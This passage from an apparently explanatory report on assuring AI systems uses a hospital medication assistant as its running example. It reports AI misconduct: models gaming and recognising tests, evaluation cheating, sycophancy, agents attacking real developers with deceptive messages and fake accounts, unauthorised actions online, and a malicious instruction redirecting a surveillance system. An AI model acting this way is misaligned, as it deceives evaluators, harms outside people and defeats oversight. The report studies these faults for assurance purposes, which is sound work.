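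The best way to handle changing conditions is to include them in the claim. Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims that state their context and limits. The hospital could name the model version, the drug list and the six approved wards in its claim, and set the claim to expire after a year, or sooner if children make up more than 22 percent of orders. The fixed date matters because no monitor covers every condition.

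Different kinds of evidence need different expiry dates. The proof about the gate remains valid while the gate's rules stay the same and the proof's assumptions hold. The pharmacists' catch rate may be out of date within months as they get used to the software. Tests against known attacks can lose much of their value as soon as someone publishes a new attack.

### Does the system behave the same way under test?

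Language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, whereas ordinary software behaves differently when tested only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars and emissions tests. Research in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones better than chance, though less well than people. In some experiments, models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned a possible test.

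*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research round-up, describes an experiment that implanted beliefs in OpenAI's o3 model about what graders reward. The model's behaviour increasingly followed the grader as training went on. Models often misjudge tests, though. Forkast reports that in one test by Apollo Research, a model tried to work out the test's purpose but was completely wrong in about 70 percent of the samples. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also mentions Claude models that broke into real companies because they had mistaken them for simulations.

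An invented calculation shows what this can do to results from before release. Suppose a model makes 10 unsafe errors per 10,000 cases in normal use, but only 1 per 10,000 when it treats a case as a test. If it recognises 80 percent of test cases, the testers measure

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 errors per 10,000.

If it also mistakes 5 percent of real cases for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 errors per 10,000,

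more than three times as high. Testing more cases wouldn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

Cheating can inflate test results too. In Kouremetis's experiment, models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks under the ordinary instructions, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. UK AISI had a language model review the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, to find cheating. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

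Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for the medication assistant than for agents with a lot of freedom, because copying a dose gives a model little reason to act differently under test. Shadow mode also helps, because the model gets live notes and its usual instructions and so has few clues that nobody will use its drafts. After release, the hospital can compare the error rate in its monthly audits with the rate in earlier tests. A large gap could come from drift or from test recognition, but either would mean the earlier rate no longer applies.

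### Why earlier checks missed real faults

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. OpenAI reported the following month that the usual pre-release tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

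OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy in its models, but no release test measured it, so the gap was in verification. In validation, users' approval was misleading, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI also said that several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial separately but might have caused the fault together. Testing each change alone could not have revealed a combined effect. Gray Swan's tracker now includes a sycophancy test, so customers have at least one measurement from outside the supplier.

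Anthropic's account from September 2025 concerns faults in operation. During August and early September, three infrastructure errors intermittently made Claude's answers worse:

- Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
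- A wrong server setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, could make the system choose the wrong next word.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small canary releases did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also varied between types of hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

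These faults also show that a system's configuration can change while the model name stays the same. The hospital's nightly run of 1,000 fixed notes might not reveal a similar fault quickly. If 0.8 percent of the notes went to the wrong server and 1 in 20 of the resulting drafts changed, the hospital would see one changed draft every two or three nights. If 16 percent went to the wrong server, it would see about eight a night.

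A 2026 case happened during testing rather than after release. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked real software developers during a cybersecurity evaluation, using deceptive messages and fake accounts. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a UK safety evaluation found agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions online.

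Testing revealed dangerous behaviour, but the behaviour also affected people outside the tests. An agent's test environment therefore needs its own hazard analysis. The results of repeating such a test on a newer model could also be hard to interpret, because a model that attacked less often might be safer or might only have detected that it was being tested.

### Safety cases that update continuously

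Any of these changes can make a safety case out of date. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao's paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, proposes a "living" safety case that ties each piece of evidence to one exact version of a model or data set. Each record contains the property measured, the method, the result, the conditions, a link to the test logs and a digital fingerprint of the tested file. When a file changes, software rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

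Zhao built a prototype and illustrates it with a chatbot that searches 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95 percent. Somebody adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80 percent, and the software calculates a new figure without a new test:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

This average is correct for the collection, but users may not consult all documents equally. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the relevant figure would be 87.5 percent.

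Later in the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. The software automatically restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4 percent. But Zhao says the likely cause is that users are asking about topics the documents don't cover well. The previous version would probably have the same gap, so restoring it might not help. A hospital would also have a more basic problem, because it can't take a fingerprint of a model that runs on the supplier's servers. Even if it could, Anthropic's infrastructure faults would have left the fingerprint unchanged.

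*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) calls for "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from operation can strengthen or invalidate earlier claims. It focuses on machines such as cars and drones. If a new component keeps the same contract (assumptions and guarantees) with its neighbours, engineers might only need to recheck that component. A change in the meaning of the information that components exchange could invalidate several other claims. For example, if the old model gave single doses and the new one gave daily doses, the gate would compare the wrong amount with the limit.

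The contract has to cover everything that matters for safety. If the hospital's contract specified only the form of the output, a new model could satisfy it while making three times as many errors that the gate can't detect.

Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and write that the rules for updating evidence still need to be developed. Zhao has a prototype and one illustrative case, but no field trial. Lee and colleagues applied their templates to a real government system for evaluating tenders, which shows that people can use such templates, but not that the templates prevent harm. A hospital can already adopt the simplest part of these proposals by keeping a table that links each claim to the version, conditions and date of its evidence.

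### How far assurance lags behind releases

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as cars, banking and defence. One architect of driver-assistance software, who aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, said that assurance methods lag two to four steps behind deployment. This is one person's estimate, and the researchers did not measure the lag. They also recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts.

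Testing of the medication assistant could easily fall behind by a similar amount. A silent trial takes at least 75 days if experts judge all 400 orders a day. If the supplier released a new model every 30 days and the hospital always installed it, by the end of each trial the hospital would be using a model two or three versions newer than the one tested.

Another interviewee described engineers who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first rerunning its controlled tests. The earlier tests no longer applied to the changed vehicle, and it went off course after the third obstacle. A fail-safe from the design phase stopped it and limited the damage.

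Restoring a tested configuration can also mean losing what a system has learned. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues about an internal test in which a malicious instruction made a surveillance system talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

The driver-assistance architect responds to the lag by planning evidence collection across the next four or five releases instead of verifying each one separately. This spreads the work, but combining the results assumes that the releases behave alike, and Gray Swan's figures are a reason to doubt that for language models. The hospital could instead change models only every 180 days and test each new version while the old one stays in use. Each version would need 75 days of testing and 180 days of use, so the contract should guarantee that it stays available for at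 least 255 days.
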